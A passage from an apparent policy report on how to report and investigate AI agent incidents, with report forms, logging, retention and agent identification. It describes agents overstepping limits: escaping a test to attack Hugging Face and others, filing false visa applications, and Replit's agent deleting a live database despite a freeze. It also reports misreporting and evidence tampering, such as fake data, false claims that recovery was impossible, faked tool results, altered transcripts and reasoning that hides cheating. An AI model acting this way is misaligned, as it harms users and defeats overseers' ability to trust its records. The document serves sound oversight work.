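| EU Code of Practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably not; the form was open to the public |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315, critical safety incident | No, according to California officials; the deception clause is arguable | No; there was no injury, and no known deception of Anthropic |
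| NIST, NSA and CISA, control incident | Yes | Probably, if filing false applications is "significant" |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, control near-miss | Not needed for the attack itself, though it could cover earlier warning signs | Possibly, if the filings were not "significant" |

Only the definition based on boundaries clearly covers the Hugging Face attack and probably covers the visa applications, but it comes from a voluntary document. It is also unclear whether the visa applications were "uninstructed", because Anthropic had asked the model to submit a form, though not the real one. Doing a task in the wrong place still breaks an implicit limit.

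### Actions directed by an attacker

The agencies define an action as "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. According to a footnote, they would treat actions resulting from prompt injection or a backdoor as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. Prompt injection hides malicious instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody deliberately built into a model.

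Once investigators know what happened, it is useful to distinguish agents that were manipulated from agents that acted unprompted. If an agent breaks into a server because a hostile web page told it to, the remedy may be to stop the agent from following instructions it finds on web pages. If it breaks in to get a better test score, filtering web pages will not help, and the developer has to look at its training and monitoring. The two kinds of event also have to be counted separately to measure how often agents exceed their limits unprompted.

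The cause of an incident is a poor test for deciding whether to report it, because it is rarely known at that point. When the supplier's money goes missing, the bookkeeper cannot tell whether the agent followed instructions hidden in a forged invoice or the model changed a digit. Hugging Face could not tell whose agent had attacked it, let alone whether somebody had directed it. If reporting depended on the cause, a deployer could say that it suspected prompt injection and file nothing while it investigated, and a company worried about embarrassment would have a reason to prolong the investigation.

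Some events will not fit either category, even after an investigation. For example, an injected instruction might tell an agent to copy one file, and the agent might then take over the whole server because that made copying easier. Nobody outside OpenAI directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but some may have acted on another agent's suggestion. The definition does not make clear whether an agent can be an adversarial source.

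A scheme can avoid the problem by requiring a report whenever an agent exceeds its permissions or harm occurs, whoever directed the action. The form can then ask for the suspected cause, accept "unknown" as an answer, and let investigators correct it later. Existing practice supports this approach. act legal explains that under the EU's arrangements for general-purpose models, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused a death is enough to require a report, and a developer that lacks some of the facts files anyway and records what is missing. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts "alleged" harm. Arnold and Llerena raise the same problem with the state laws, since a company may not be able to tell whether an event involved deception or greater risk until somebody has gathered the information the report was supposed to provide.

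### One event or many

A scheme also has to define what counts as one event. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. It is unclear when an incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure is one incident or several, and how to count harm from one model spread across many deployments.

The number of incidents depends on what is counted. Anthropic reported three incidents because its models had broken into three organisations. But all three had the same cause, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular that left a test environment connected to the internet, according to the Office of Rep. Casar. Counted by cause, they would be one incident. The visa applications could be 20 incidents (one for each form), two (the episodes in May and August), or one recurring failure. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents and thousands of separate actions,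 yet almost everyone describes it as one incident.

The official definitions leave room for grouping events into one incident. The OECD's covers a "series of events", and the US agencies' covers an occurrence involving "one or more" agents. Neither specifies how closely the events must be connected. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that EU digital laws often use "event" for a situation that could lead to an incident, whereas the OECD uses it for one that has already caused harm. Counts of "events" from different schemes may therefore not be comparable.

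The choice can determine whether anyone has to report. Suppose the accounting agent has a flaw that sends one payment to the wrong place at each of 5,000 firms, and each firm loses €400. No single loss looks like "serious harm to property" under the EU definition, but together they total €2 million. A company that treated each payment as a separate incident could stay below the threshold indefinitely. Under a scheme with a low threshold, a company would instead be tempted to combine the 5,000 failures into one report to make its product look safer.

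The person filing a report usually cannot tell whether other firms had failures with the same cause. Each reporter should therefore describe the episode it can see, giving the dates, the number of agent runs and everyone known to have been affected. The body that receives the reports can then link those that appear to share a cause, while keeping the original records separate in case the link is wrong. The product's developer or deployer may see failures across many customers, so it should add up the losses from a suspected common cause before deciding that they fall below a threshold.

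## What the report should ask about the model, scaffolding, tools and user

Several parties each hold part of the evidence, so the form has to ask each one about its own part. Asking everyone the same questions will produce many blanks and guesses. In the invoice case, the bookkeeper does not know which version of the model the agent ran on, and the model's developer does not know about the timber supplier. The form also has to accept reports from people who know almost nothing about AI.

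### Working back from the causes

Ezell and colleagues begin with the possible causes of an incident and ask what information would reveal each one. They sort the causes into three groups:

- System factors are in place before the task starts. They include the training data, the training methods, the scaffolding and the system prompt, which is a standing set of instructions that the model receives with every task.
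- Contextual factors belong to the particular task, such as a vague instruction, a faulty tool or a web page with false information.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in handling the task. The agent may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly. The term describes behaviour and does not assume that agents think as people do.

One incident can involve contextual factors, system factors and cognitive errors. Suppose a forged invoice fooled an accounting agent. The forgery is a contextual factor, the scaffolding's failure to check new account numbers is a system factor, and the model's acceptance of the forgery is a cognitive error. The email provider could address the first, the deployer the second, and the developer the third.

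The table condenses the links that Ezell and colleagues draw between information and causes.

| Information | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| System prompt, scaffolding logs, system documentation, record of recent changes | System factors |
| User's instructions, and outside material such as emails and web pages | Contextual factors |
| Each tool's identity, version, access requirements, state and errors | Contextual factors |
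| The model's reasoning, responses and actions, with times and identifiers | All three |
| Exact settings, and access to the same model | All three, mainly by re-running the incident |

Users can supply little beyond contextual evidence. If a scheme relied on their reports alone, investigators would keep blaming vague instructions and misleading web pages, whatever the real cause. The most informative evidence is the trace, which the deployer and developer hold, but the model's written reasoning in the trace does not always match the process that produced its action.

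Ezell and colleagues would put only part of this information in the report itself, including the exact model and system versions, links to public documentation, a description of each tool and redacted logs. Companies would keep the full logs for investigators who ask.

Applying the framework to EchoLeak using public information showed that Copilot's scaffolding had failed to stop a malicious email. It remained unclear whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for a genuine request or had recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway. These two failures would probably need different fixes, and the model's reasoning might show which one occurred.

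### Memory, autonomy and delegation

Pustozerova and colleagues list 17 elements that a report on a compromised agent should cover. The earlier framework omits several of them or gives them much less attention.

The form should ask what the agent read from memory during the incident, and when and from what source it had saved each entry. If an attacker tricked an accounting agent into saving a false account number in March, the trace of a payment in June would show the agent correctly using its saved details, but not that those details were false. The form should also ask what the agent wrote to memory during the incident, since a bad entry could cause the next one.

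The form also has to separate an agent's designed autonomy from its actual autonomy. The accounting software may be able to ask for approval before every payment, but the bookkeeper may have switched that feature off. A form that covered only the product's features would record a safeguard that was not in use. Similarly, Pustozerova and colleagues want to know both which tools the agent could use and which it did use. They compare agents to Android apps, which often request more permissions than they need.

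When a person gives a task to one agent and that agent delegates part of it to another, the report should list each handover, starting with the person who began the task. It should also record whose identity each agent used for each tool call. Otherwise an investigator cannot easily tell whether an agent got around an access control or had too much access to begin with.

The report should also include messages between agents, because the trace of any one agent on OpenAI's message board would have given only a partial view of how the attack spread. The form needs a plain description beside each raw event, since a log may record that an agent clicked on a certain part of a web page without recording that the "approve" button was there.

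Pustozerova and colleagues wrote their list for security incidents, in which an attacker compromises an agent, but they suggest it could also describe agents that cause incidents themselves. Using the same fields for both makes sense because the person reporting rarely knows at first whether an attacker was involved.

However, the list includes authentication tokens, which should be removed because they can work like passwords. A report should identify the credential without containing it. The list is based on expert judgement rather than trials with real reports, and many deployers may be unable to complete it. As Pustozerova and colleagues point out, the EU's logging rules do not prescribe fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. A deployer could follow those rules and still have nothing to enter for these items.

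### Where the proposals disagree

Two other proposals are general templates for AI incidents. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) chose 29 questions for the OECD from 88 candidates in four existing sources. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, the reporter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template with 17 required fields, one of which is filled in automatically.

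Proposals differ on whether a report must give the model's name and version. The OECD makes both optional, which lets almost anyone file a report. Sidhu and colleagues require both, and their template accepts "unknown" for dates and numbers but not for the model, so someone who doesn't know the model, like the timber supplier, couldn't complete it. Ezell and colleagues want the exact version because investigators need it to group incidents from the same system and to re-run them. That is a good reason to require the version from the deployer or developer, but not from the timber supplier.

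The proposals also differ on how soon to ask about causes. The OECD's mandatory question offers answers such as "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error", but not "unknown", so the bookkeeper must give a conclusion that an investigator might need weeks to reach. Sidhu and colleagues ask for suspected factors and accept "unknown", which is better for a first report. Ezell and colleagues focus on giving investigators enough evidence to work out the cause later.

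Another disagreement is over whether reports should include free text. Pustozerova and colleagues prefer categories, to protect privacy. The OECD requires a written description, and Sidhu and colleagues combine text with tick-boxes. Categories make reports easier to compare, but they go out of date. Neither general template has a category for coding agents. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated record in its incident monitor, lists the agent's tasks as content generation and "interaction support/chatbots". Someone searching the monitor for agents that can delete data would not think to look under those categories. A scheme could collect the written description in confidence and publish only the categories.

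Both general templates cover little of what distinguishes agents from other AI systems. The OECD template has no field for tools, and it records the system's maximum autonomy but not its autonomy at the time of the incident. Sidhu and colleagues put autonomy and tools in one optional text box. Neither template covers memory or the identity the agent used. The technical proposals cover these points but are far too demanding for a member of the public, so it makes sense to divide the form into layers.

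### A first notice that anyone can file

Drug safety reporting offers a model for the first layer. Regulators generally treat a report of a suspected side effect as valid once it has four elements: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspect product and a suspected reaction. The patient's age or initials can be enough to meet the patient requirement, and the reporter does not have to prove that the drug caused the reaction. Details such as the dose and the patient's medical history are valuable but can be added later.

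| Drug report | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Someone the scheme can contact |
| Patient | A person, organisation or computer system that the event affected |
| Suspect product | A named agent, or a reason to suspect an unidentified one |
| Reaction | What happened, in ordinary words, and roughly when |

An incident report has to require less detail about the suspected agent than a drug safety report requires about the suspect product. A patient can usually read the drug's name on the packet, but Hugging Face could not name the agent even with detailed logs. The reporter might instead give a reason to suspect an agent, such as the speed of the actions or the wording of a message. This will let in some reports of ordinary fraud, but filtering those out later does less harm than rejecting a report like Hugging Face's.

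Developers may know which agent misbehaved but not whom it harmed, so the report should let them identify an affected party by a website address alone.

With a few additions, these four elements become a notice of seven questions:

1. Who are you, how can the scheme reach you, and what is your connection to the event?
2. What happened, and when did you notice?
3. Who or what did it affect?
4. Which agent do you suspect, or why do you suspect one?
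5. Has this happened, or have you found a weakness that could let it happen?
6. Is it still going on, and has anyone reset or restored the system?
7. Do you have a payment reference, conversation link, screenshot or anything else that could help to trace it?

The fifth question might have helped Services Australia, whose staff received news of an intrusion labelled as a "security vulnerability". The last question can replace dozens of technical ones. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI's users can include a conversation's identifier with their feedback, which lets the company find the matching logs.

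The notice should be easy for ordinary people to file, because automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### A technical supplement from each party

The receiving body gives the notice a number and uses it to request a supplement from each party that may hold evidence. Each party completes only its own part, and a company with several roles completes the part for each role.

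| Party | What the supplement asks |
|---|---|
| Developer | Exact model version and settings, recent changes to the model, any safety alerts, similar reports |
| Deployer | Product version, model requested, system prompt, recent changes, memory reads and writes, tools available and used, approvals required and given, other agents involved and their messages |
| Tool provider | Requests received, login and permissions used, actions taken, errors, state before and after |
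| User | Instructions given, accounts connected, settings changed, approvals clicked |
| Affected party | Extent of the harm, when it began and ended, its own records of the event |

The answers will sometimes conflict. Computers' clocks can differ, so every recorded time needs a time zone and a source. People can also honestly disagree about what happened. For example, a user may remember forbidding an action that is marked as approved in the deployer's log. The scheme should keep both answers and show who gave each, at least until an investigator can settle the matter.

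The report should also record how the reporter knows each important answer. The options could be "I saw it", "a log or other record shows it", "someone told me" and "it comes from the agent's own account". The last option has no counterpart in drug safety. Agents often give fluent explanations of their own behavior, and those explanations can be wrong.

### Material kept for investigators

The third layer holds material that is too sensitive or too bulky for a routine report. It includes complete inputs and outputs, raw reasoning, memory contents, the scaffolding's code and access to the same model version for re-running the incident. The report needs only to list what exists, who holds it and when they plan to delete it.

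Keeping this material out of routine reports protects customers' privacy and also limits what an attacker could gain from them. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately cause an incident at a company that has to report, in order to make its confidential information public.

### When to accept "unknown"

A first notice should accept "unknown" for the agent's identity, the model, the start date, the number of people affected, the cause and whether an attacker was involved, because the reporter often has no way to find these out. If these fields were compulsory, reporters would guess, and people using the database couldn't tell the guesses from facts. Looking for the answers would also delay the notice. The scheme can still require a description of the event and some way to ask further questions.

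The supplement should be stricter, because "unknown" can cover several different situations. A deployer that kept no record of memory writes should answer "not recorded", which is useful information about its logging. A company that has the answer but considers it confidential should say so, and one that is still looking should give a date by which it expects to know. "Does not apply" should also be a separate answer, so that an agent with no memory is not confused with one whose memory nobody checked.

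Some questions should not allow "unknown" as an answer. A deployer can always say which product it was running and which model it requested. If the developer provides several versions under one name, it can look up which one was used.

### The Replit deletion

Replit is a platform where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. According to TechTarget, serious problems began on 17 July, when Lemkin complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and reports. He then posted what appeared to be screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had deleted the app's live database during a freeze on all changes.

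The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 of companies, according to SaaStr. The agent could reach them because development work and live data shared one database, which SaaStr had not realised. SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything. After the deletion, the agent claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that nobody could restore it. Lemkin recovered the data manually (Fortune, 2025).

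Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database and called this "unacceptable". The company began separating development databases from live ones. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and said Replit would conduct a postmortem, according to NDTV. Replit does not appear to have published any findings from it.

The table shows the main fields, filled in from these and a few other public accounts. "Disputed" means that the accounts conflict or that the agent's own statements are the only source for the answer. "Missing" means that the answer is not in any of the accounts.

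| Field | Public answer | Status | Who could supply or settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Jason Lemkin, as user and affected party | Known | – |
| Affected party | SaaStr, with about 2,400 records | Known | – |
| Suspected agent | Replit's agent | Known | – |
| What happened | The agent deleted data from the live database | Known | – |
| Date of deletion | 18 or 19 July, according to two incident databases; possibly 17 July | Disputed | Replit or its database supplier |
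| Permanent loss | No, according to SaaStr; yes, according to the OECD record | Disputed | SaaStr |
| Model and version | – | Missing | Replit |
| System prompt and scaffolding version | – | Missing | Replit |
| User's instructions | Eleven warnings not to make changes | Known | – |
| Whether anything enforced the freeze | Fortune describes a protective measure; SaaStr calls enforcement impossible on Replit | Disputed | Replit |
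| Tool and access | Direct access to one database for development and live data | Known | – |
| Exact command and result | – | Missing | Replit or its database supplier |
| Login used | – | Missing | Replit or its database supplier |
| Memory reads and writes | – | Missing | Replit |
| Other agents involved | – | Missing | Replit |
| Reason for the fake data | To hide the deletion, according to the OECD record; to cover up bugs, according to Lemkin's post | Disputed | Replit, from the trace |
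| Suspected cause | The agent said it had panicked when database queries came back empty | Disputed | Replit and the model's developer, from the trace |
| Action taken | Separate databases and better recovery tools | Known | – |

Seven of the 18 fields are known, five are disputed and six are missing. These accounts do not name the model, although this was one of the best-known agent failures of 2025. Lemkin could have completed the first notice in minutes. A longer questionnaire for him would have achieved little, because Replit could probably have supplied all six missing answers.

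The disputed fields show why reports need sources and corrections. On the day, Lemkin might honestly have reported a permanent loss, because the agent had said that recovery was impossible. If the entry had been marked "the agent told me", readers would have known to be careful, and a follow-up could have corrected it. The OECD record still describes "permanent data loss". SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so its false claim may have come from ignorance rather than an attempt to deceive. Lemkin later told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's account if he had known more about how AI systems "lie".

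Even the date of the deletion is uncertain. The OECD record gives 19 July, while the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page gives 18 July. Lemkin announced the deletion in an 18 July post that The Stack reproduces, so 19 July is too late. The deletion may have happened on 17 July, when the serious trouble began. The databases may have recorded the dates of posts or news stories. A form with separate boxes for the dates of the event and its discovery would prevent this confusion.

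A database supplier might be able to settle the date. According to Replit's documentation, its live databases run on Neon, an outside service. If that was already true in July 2025, Neon may have had its own record of the deletion. Lemkin would have had no reason to think of asking Neon, so the receiving body should ask the deployer to name its suppliers.

Restoring a system can destroy evidence. The Stack quotes Replit documentation saying that a rollback also reverted the "AI conversation context". Replit's current documentation also says that restoring an earlier checkpoint resets the agent's memory. The first notice therefore asks whether anyone has restored the system, and it should advise reporters to save a copy of the conversation before they restore anything.

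### The objection that long forms put people off

Each extra question gives reporters another reason to give up. Perset and colleagues made most of the OECD's questions optional to streamline reporting, and Pustozerova and colleagues worry about the administrative burden. Neither group measured how many reports are lost when a question is added. A new scheme could find out by giving a shorter form to some reporters, chosen at random, and comparing how many people finish each version and how useful their answers are.

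The layers spare the public much of the work. The timber supplier would answer seven questions, several of them with "unknown". Companies that already hold the records would complete the long supplement, and software could fill in many of its fields from their logs. The receiving body would not need a supplement for every notice. If an agent ordered the wrong printer paper, for example, the body would have no reason to search the agent's memory unless hundreds of other customers reported the same thing.

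Layers also create a risk that the supplements never arrive. The scheme would then have thousands of short notices and little information about what caused the incidents. Sidhu and colleagues similarly argue that open-ended questions may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows. A voluntary scheme can reduce the risk by publishing how many of its requests each company has answered. It could also accept partial supplements, since even the product version and list of tools from a deployer would help narrow down the cause.

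Small deployers will find the supplement hardest to complete. The accounting-software company may have only a few engineers and no record of what its agent reads from memory. The scheme should accept its report even if it answers "not recorded". A short form avoids losing people who are willing to report but would run out of patience, though it won't persuade those who stay silent for other reasons, such as fear of blame.

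## Keeping the evidence an investigation will need

By the time a deployer has to answer "not recorded" on a report form, it is usually too late to recover the missing information. The full input that an agent's model received exists for only seconds unless it is saved, and an update a week later may replace the scaffolding that built it. Companies therefore have to decide what to record before they know which tasks will go wrong.

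### What to record during every task

The trace should cover every component, as Ezell and colleagues recommend, including the filters, the code that interprets the model's output and any second model that checks the first. In the invoice case, a log of the model alone might show the wrong account number in the input, but only the scaffolding's log would show whether the number came from the email or from the agent's memory.

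Pustozerova and colleagues consider the model's input even more important than the rest of the trace. An attacker's text may be in the input only briefly, so they want deployers to store as much of the input as possible. For outside material the agent consulted, a version number is enough if the source keeps old versions. But if the agent can write to its own memory, the deployer should save a full copy of that memory.

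Companies should also save the details that the report form will require: the exact versions and settings of the model and scaffolding, each tool's version and state, the permissions in force, and every human approval. Each approval record should include what the approver's screen showed, because a bookkeeper who approved "Pay timber supplier €4,200" may not have seen the account number.

The scaffolding is the natural place to do this recording because, as Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) points out, it handles every input before the model does and every tool call before it runs. The guide also recommends recording a hash of the agent's configuration. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. Investigators could use the hash to find every task that ran on the same configuration, provided the deployer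 had kept a copy of each configuration.

Recording all this costs money and takes up storage, and nobody yet knows how much activity before and after an incident a log needs to cover. A small deployer could start with the minimum that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends: prompts, outputs, tool calls, searches of stored documents, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. That list omits versions and approvals, so an investigator could not use it to tell whether last week's update caused the wrong payment. Adding those two items would take little space.

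### Joining logs from different companies

At least three companies hold the evidence in the invoice case, and the payment service may have handled thousands of other payments that morning. To make the relevant log entries easy to find, the scaffolding should create a random identifier when the task starts and send it with every call, including calls to other agents. Each company then saves the identifier in its own log.

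Under a Model Context Protocol convention, an agent's message to a tool can carry the identifier in a field called "traceparent". The field follows a general web standard, and some software already uses it. But the convention does not require a payment service to save what it receives. In September 2026, Duraphe's *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* still found that the protocol lacked built-in standards for tracing and logging. An agent that clicks through a bank's ordinary website may have no such field, so investigators would have to rely on the payment reference.

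Suppose all three companies did save the identifier. Compared with the deployer's clock, the developer's is 40 seconds ahead and the payment service's is two minutes behind, but the investigators do not know this. The table lists the entries in the order the events actually happened.

| Event | Whose log | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding sends the input to the model | Deployer | 10:02:00 |
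| Model receives the input | Developer | 10:02:41 |
| Model returns a payment request | Developer | 10:02:49 |
| Payment request reaches the scaffolding | Deployer | 10:02:10 |
| Bookkeeper approves the payment | Deployer | 10:02:40 |
| Scaffolding sends the payment request on | Deployer | 10:02:41 |
| Payment service receives it | Tool provider | 10:00:42 |
| Payment service transfers the money and confirms | Tool provider | 10:00:44 |
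| Confirmation reaches the scaffolding | Deployer | 10:02:45 |

If investigators sorted these entries by recorded time, the money would appear to leave the account almost two minutes before the bookkeeper approved the payment. They might well conclude that the agent had ignored a safeguard.

They can correct the clocks because a message cannot arrive before it is sent. By the deployer's clock, the payment service must have received the request no earlier than 10:02:41 and confirmed the payment no later than 10:02:45, so its clock must be between 1 minute 59 seconds and 2 minutes 1 second behind the deployer's. By the same reasoning, the developer's clock is 39 to 41 seconds ahead. The corrected times show that the transfer took place three to five seconds after the approval.

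This method depends on the shared identifier to show that the entries describe the same payment. It would also fail if somebody had reset one of the clocks during the task, so companies should log clock changes too. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, the US cybersecurity agency warns that a log with unreliable timestamps can be useless in an incident, even when it is fully connected to the company's monitoring.

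### Finding out whose agent it was

An affected party usually has no task identifier. A website's owner may know only that something submitted 40 false forms overnight, which network addresses it used, and which browser it appeared to be. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that the addresses and browser name are weak clues, because any program can copy a browser's name, and cloud companies share addresses between customers and reassign them.

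Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets agents sign their requests to websites. The agent's operator signs each request with a private key and publishes the matching public key on its web domain. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, whoever sent the request had access to the operator's private key.

A signature may prove that a company's agent contacted a website without proving what the agent submitted. The signature must cover the domain the agent is contacting, but covering the exact page is optional, and it covers a form's contents only if the agent adds a separate code for them. The website should save the public key along with the signed request, because operators replace their keys and remove old ones.

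The signature may identify only the company that runs the agent. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies run agents, signs browser traffic with the service's own key, so an affected website would have to ask Amazon which customer was responsible. Amazon plans to introduce keys for individual customers. Chan and colleagues use car licence plates as an analogy for linking agents to people. The person's identity need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only to authorised parties, for example for legal action.

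Another approach gives each user of a shared agent a code, which lets a website block one account without learning who the user is. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes this code as a "Hashed User ID". A website could quote the code in an incident report, and the agent's operator could then look up the account.

Investigators need to identify both the software and the particular copy that was running. The software's version helps them find other deployers with the same flaw, and the copy's identity leads them to the right trace. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that people working on internet standards have not always clearly distinguished the software from the running copy.

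Adoption of signed agent requests was patchy in late 2026. A working group at the IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet, adopted Web Bot Auth on 1 September, but the standard was not finished. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Google signs only some and calls its system experimental. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some requests from Muse, its personal agent, around 12 October, but that few carried a signature by the end of the month. This leaves a large gap, because *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (Southern, 2026) reports that Muse sends most of the agent requests seen by one security firm. Work on tracing tasks as agents delegate them is at an earlier stage. The IETF's November session on the subject was a preliminary meeting to discuss what a working group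 might cover.

When an agent uses a person's login, the service's log records only the person. A standard published in 2020 allows one access token, the digital pass a program shows to a service, to identify both the person and the agent. Most agent systems do not use this standard, according to Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026).

Coding agents already provide some of the missing information. Claude Code and Codex give a session identifier to the programs they launch. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a way to carry such identifiers into Amazon's cloud audit logs. An administrator could then see whether an engineer or the engineer's agent had deleted a file. The method relies on agents not trying to hide, which is a reasonable assumption for ordinary mistakes.

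All these schemes miss agents that run outside them. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) warns that an agent working in a customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer. Someone running an open-weight model at home has no obligation to sign anything. Agents that escape from a test may also act through other people's systems, as OpenAI's did when they used a storage customer's account and took over an application on Modal. Any signatures on that traffic could have pointed to the wrong company.

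For such cases, a scheme needs a way to match the affected website's records with those of developers and cloud companies. The website would send the receiving body the times, the addresses contacted and any unusual text or file names, and the receiving body would then ask developers and cloud companies to search their records of outgoing traffic. They can do this only if they keep those records, including for tests. The voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends routing any network access that agents need through a monitored gateway and setting up a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents.

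### How long to keep the records

The EU's AI Act requires the companies that provide high-risk AI systems (Article 19) and the organisations that deploy them (Article 26) to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. However, Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for another. An agent that pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk even after those dates.

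Developers' default retention periods are shorter. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI keeps records for 30 days by default, as Anthropic did in August 2025. Anthropic kept them for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. An agent's mistake is not normally a violation, so the records needed to investigate it would be among the first deleted.

Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible when a zero-retention contract leaves the developer with no records. They suggest that strict eligibility rules for these contracts could at least reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse. A developer could also require these customers to keep their own traces. That would preserve most of the evidence, but not the raw reasoning, which OpenAI does not give to customers.

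Keeping evidence for thirty days would have been enough for the Hugging Face attack. It might not have been enough for the Medicare intrusion, which OpenAI took up to 54 days to find, and it would not have been enough for the visa application from May. Six months would have covered all three, but only a month or two would have remained when the State Department heard about the first application.

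Affected parties need to keep their own records for even longer, because they are often the last to learn of an incident. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia 83 days after the intrusion. If the agency had kept its server logs for only 60 days, it could not have checked OpenAI's account of what the agent took. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even keeping logs for six months may not be enough when an attacker compromises an agent gradually, for example by planting entries in its memory.

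A sensible compromise would be to keep complete traces for at least six months and a slimmer record for two years. The slimmer record would include versions, tool calls, approvals and outgoing connections, but not the text of emails and conversations. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs longer when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases through a user's accounts.

Once somebody files a report, the normal deletion schedule should stop for the records involved. Lawyers call an instruction to do this a legal hold. Ezell and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which a company extends a default retention period if an investigation needs more time. In the invoice case, the receiving body would send a hold to the accounting-software company, the developer, the email provider and the payment service on the day the bookkeeper's notice arrived. Waiting for the detailed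 technical reports could use up several weeks of a 30-day retention period.

The hold should name the task identifier, the product and the relevant dates. If the agent used a saved memory, those dates have to go back to when it saved that memory. The developer should also keep the same model version available in case investigators need to re-run the task. Companies should find a hold easier to accept because it requires them to keep their records, not to hand them over. The hold should have an end date so that private data is not stored indefinitely, but the receiving body should be able to extend it. Under a voluntary scheme, a hold can only be a request, and no hold can recover records that a company never stored.

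### When an agent can change its own logs

Some of OpenAI's agents faked tool results and tried to alter their transcripts, so a logging system has to account for the possibility that an agent will tamper with the evidence. If a coding agent can edit any file on a laptop, including its own log, investigators can't tell from the log alone whether the agent changed it.

Before carrying out each tool call, the scaffolding should write a log entry and send it to storage that the agent cannot change. Logs from other companies provide a second check. For example, investigators can identify a fake payment confirmation because the payment service has no matching entry under the same task identifier.

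People may also want to change a log, especially if it could cost their company money. A hash chain makes changes easier to detect. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so if someone changes an account number in entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. A company that controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so it should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the company. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source system of this kind, in which the agent's vendor runs the log but the customer can verify that nobody has edited it.

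A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the scaffolding wrote it, or that the scaffolding recorded everything. The Linux Foundation's TRACE standard can help with part of this problem by using hardware to authenticate evidence about an agent while it runs (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*). Such evidence could help confirm that a deployer was running the version it reported, but it would not explain why the model chose the wrong account.

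### How far to trust the model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning can reveal a plan to misbehave. Ezell and colleagues describe 2025 research by Baker and colleagues in which an OpenAI agent wrote out a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests. The same research found that strongly penalising a model for such reasoning during training can lead it to hide the bad behaviour instead.

Reasoning that describes a plan to cheat is stronger evidence than reasoning that looks innocent. Investigators should ask the developer whether it trained the model to change what it writes in its reasoning. If so, the absence of a suspicious plan is much weaker evidence of innocence. Even without such training, the reasoning can be a poor guide to what produced an action. Ezell and colleagues support this with a 2023 study, which shows that the problem exists but not how common it is in current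 models.

The same uncertainty applies to METR's 2026 investigation, because much of what it found about the agents' motives came from their reasoning. The same motive appeared in many transcripts, which makes it more believable than if only one agent had given it, but agents running on the same model could share the same misleading habits.

Investigators can use the reasoning to decide what to check. Suppose the accounting agent wrote that it had taken the supplier's account number from last year's notes. If the memory log shows that it never opened those notes, the explanation is wrong. If it did open them, the explanation is more plausible, but re-running the task without the notes would better test whether they made the difference.

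### Keeping more than the public sees

A complete trace of the invoice task could contain the bookkeeper's emails, the supplier's bank details and messages from people who have never used an agent. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that companies keep logging but treat the logs as archives of sensitive data. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a company needs to keep from the information a report should disclose. They suggest different levels of detail for public reports, for reproducing an incident and for court cases.

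In the invoice case, the deployer could encrypt the full trace and keep it on its own systems. The receiving body would get the versions, a list of tool calls and the hashes, and investigators could ask for the entries with that task identifier. The public would see only a short description and a category. Each time someone opened the full trace, the system would record who and why.

Hashes can leak information. Account numbers, for example, have few enough possible values that someone could hash each one and look for a match. Combining the account number with a secret random value before hashing prevents this.

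Flanagan also worries that different services could use identifiers to link a person's activities. An agent's instructions may be especially revealing, for instance if someone asks for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview their employer doesn't know about. The scaffolding should therefore create a new identifier for every task and send each tool only the instructions it needs.

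Pustozerova and colleagues describe how someone could use published totals to learn about a competitor's incident, by filing carefully designed false reports and comparing them with the published figures. Hiding categories with very few reports would not fully prevent this, because the false reports could push a category over the minimum for publication. The receiving body would need to check that reports are real before counting them.

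## Working out which parts contributed to the harm

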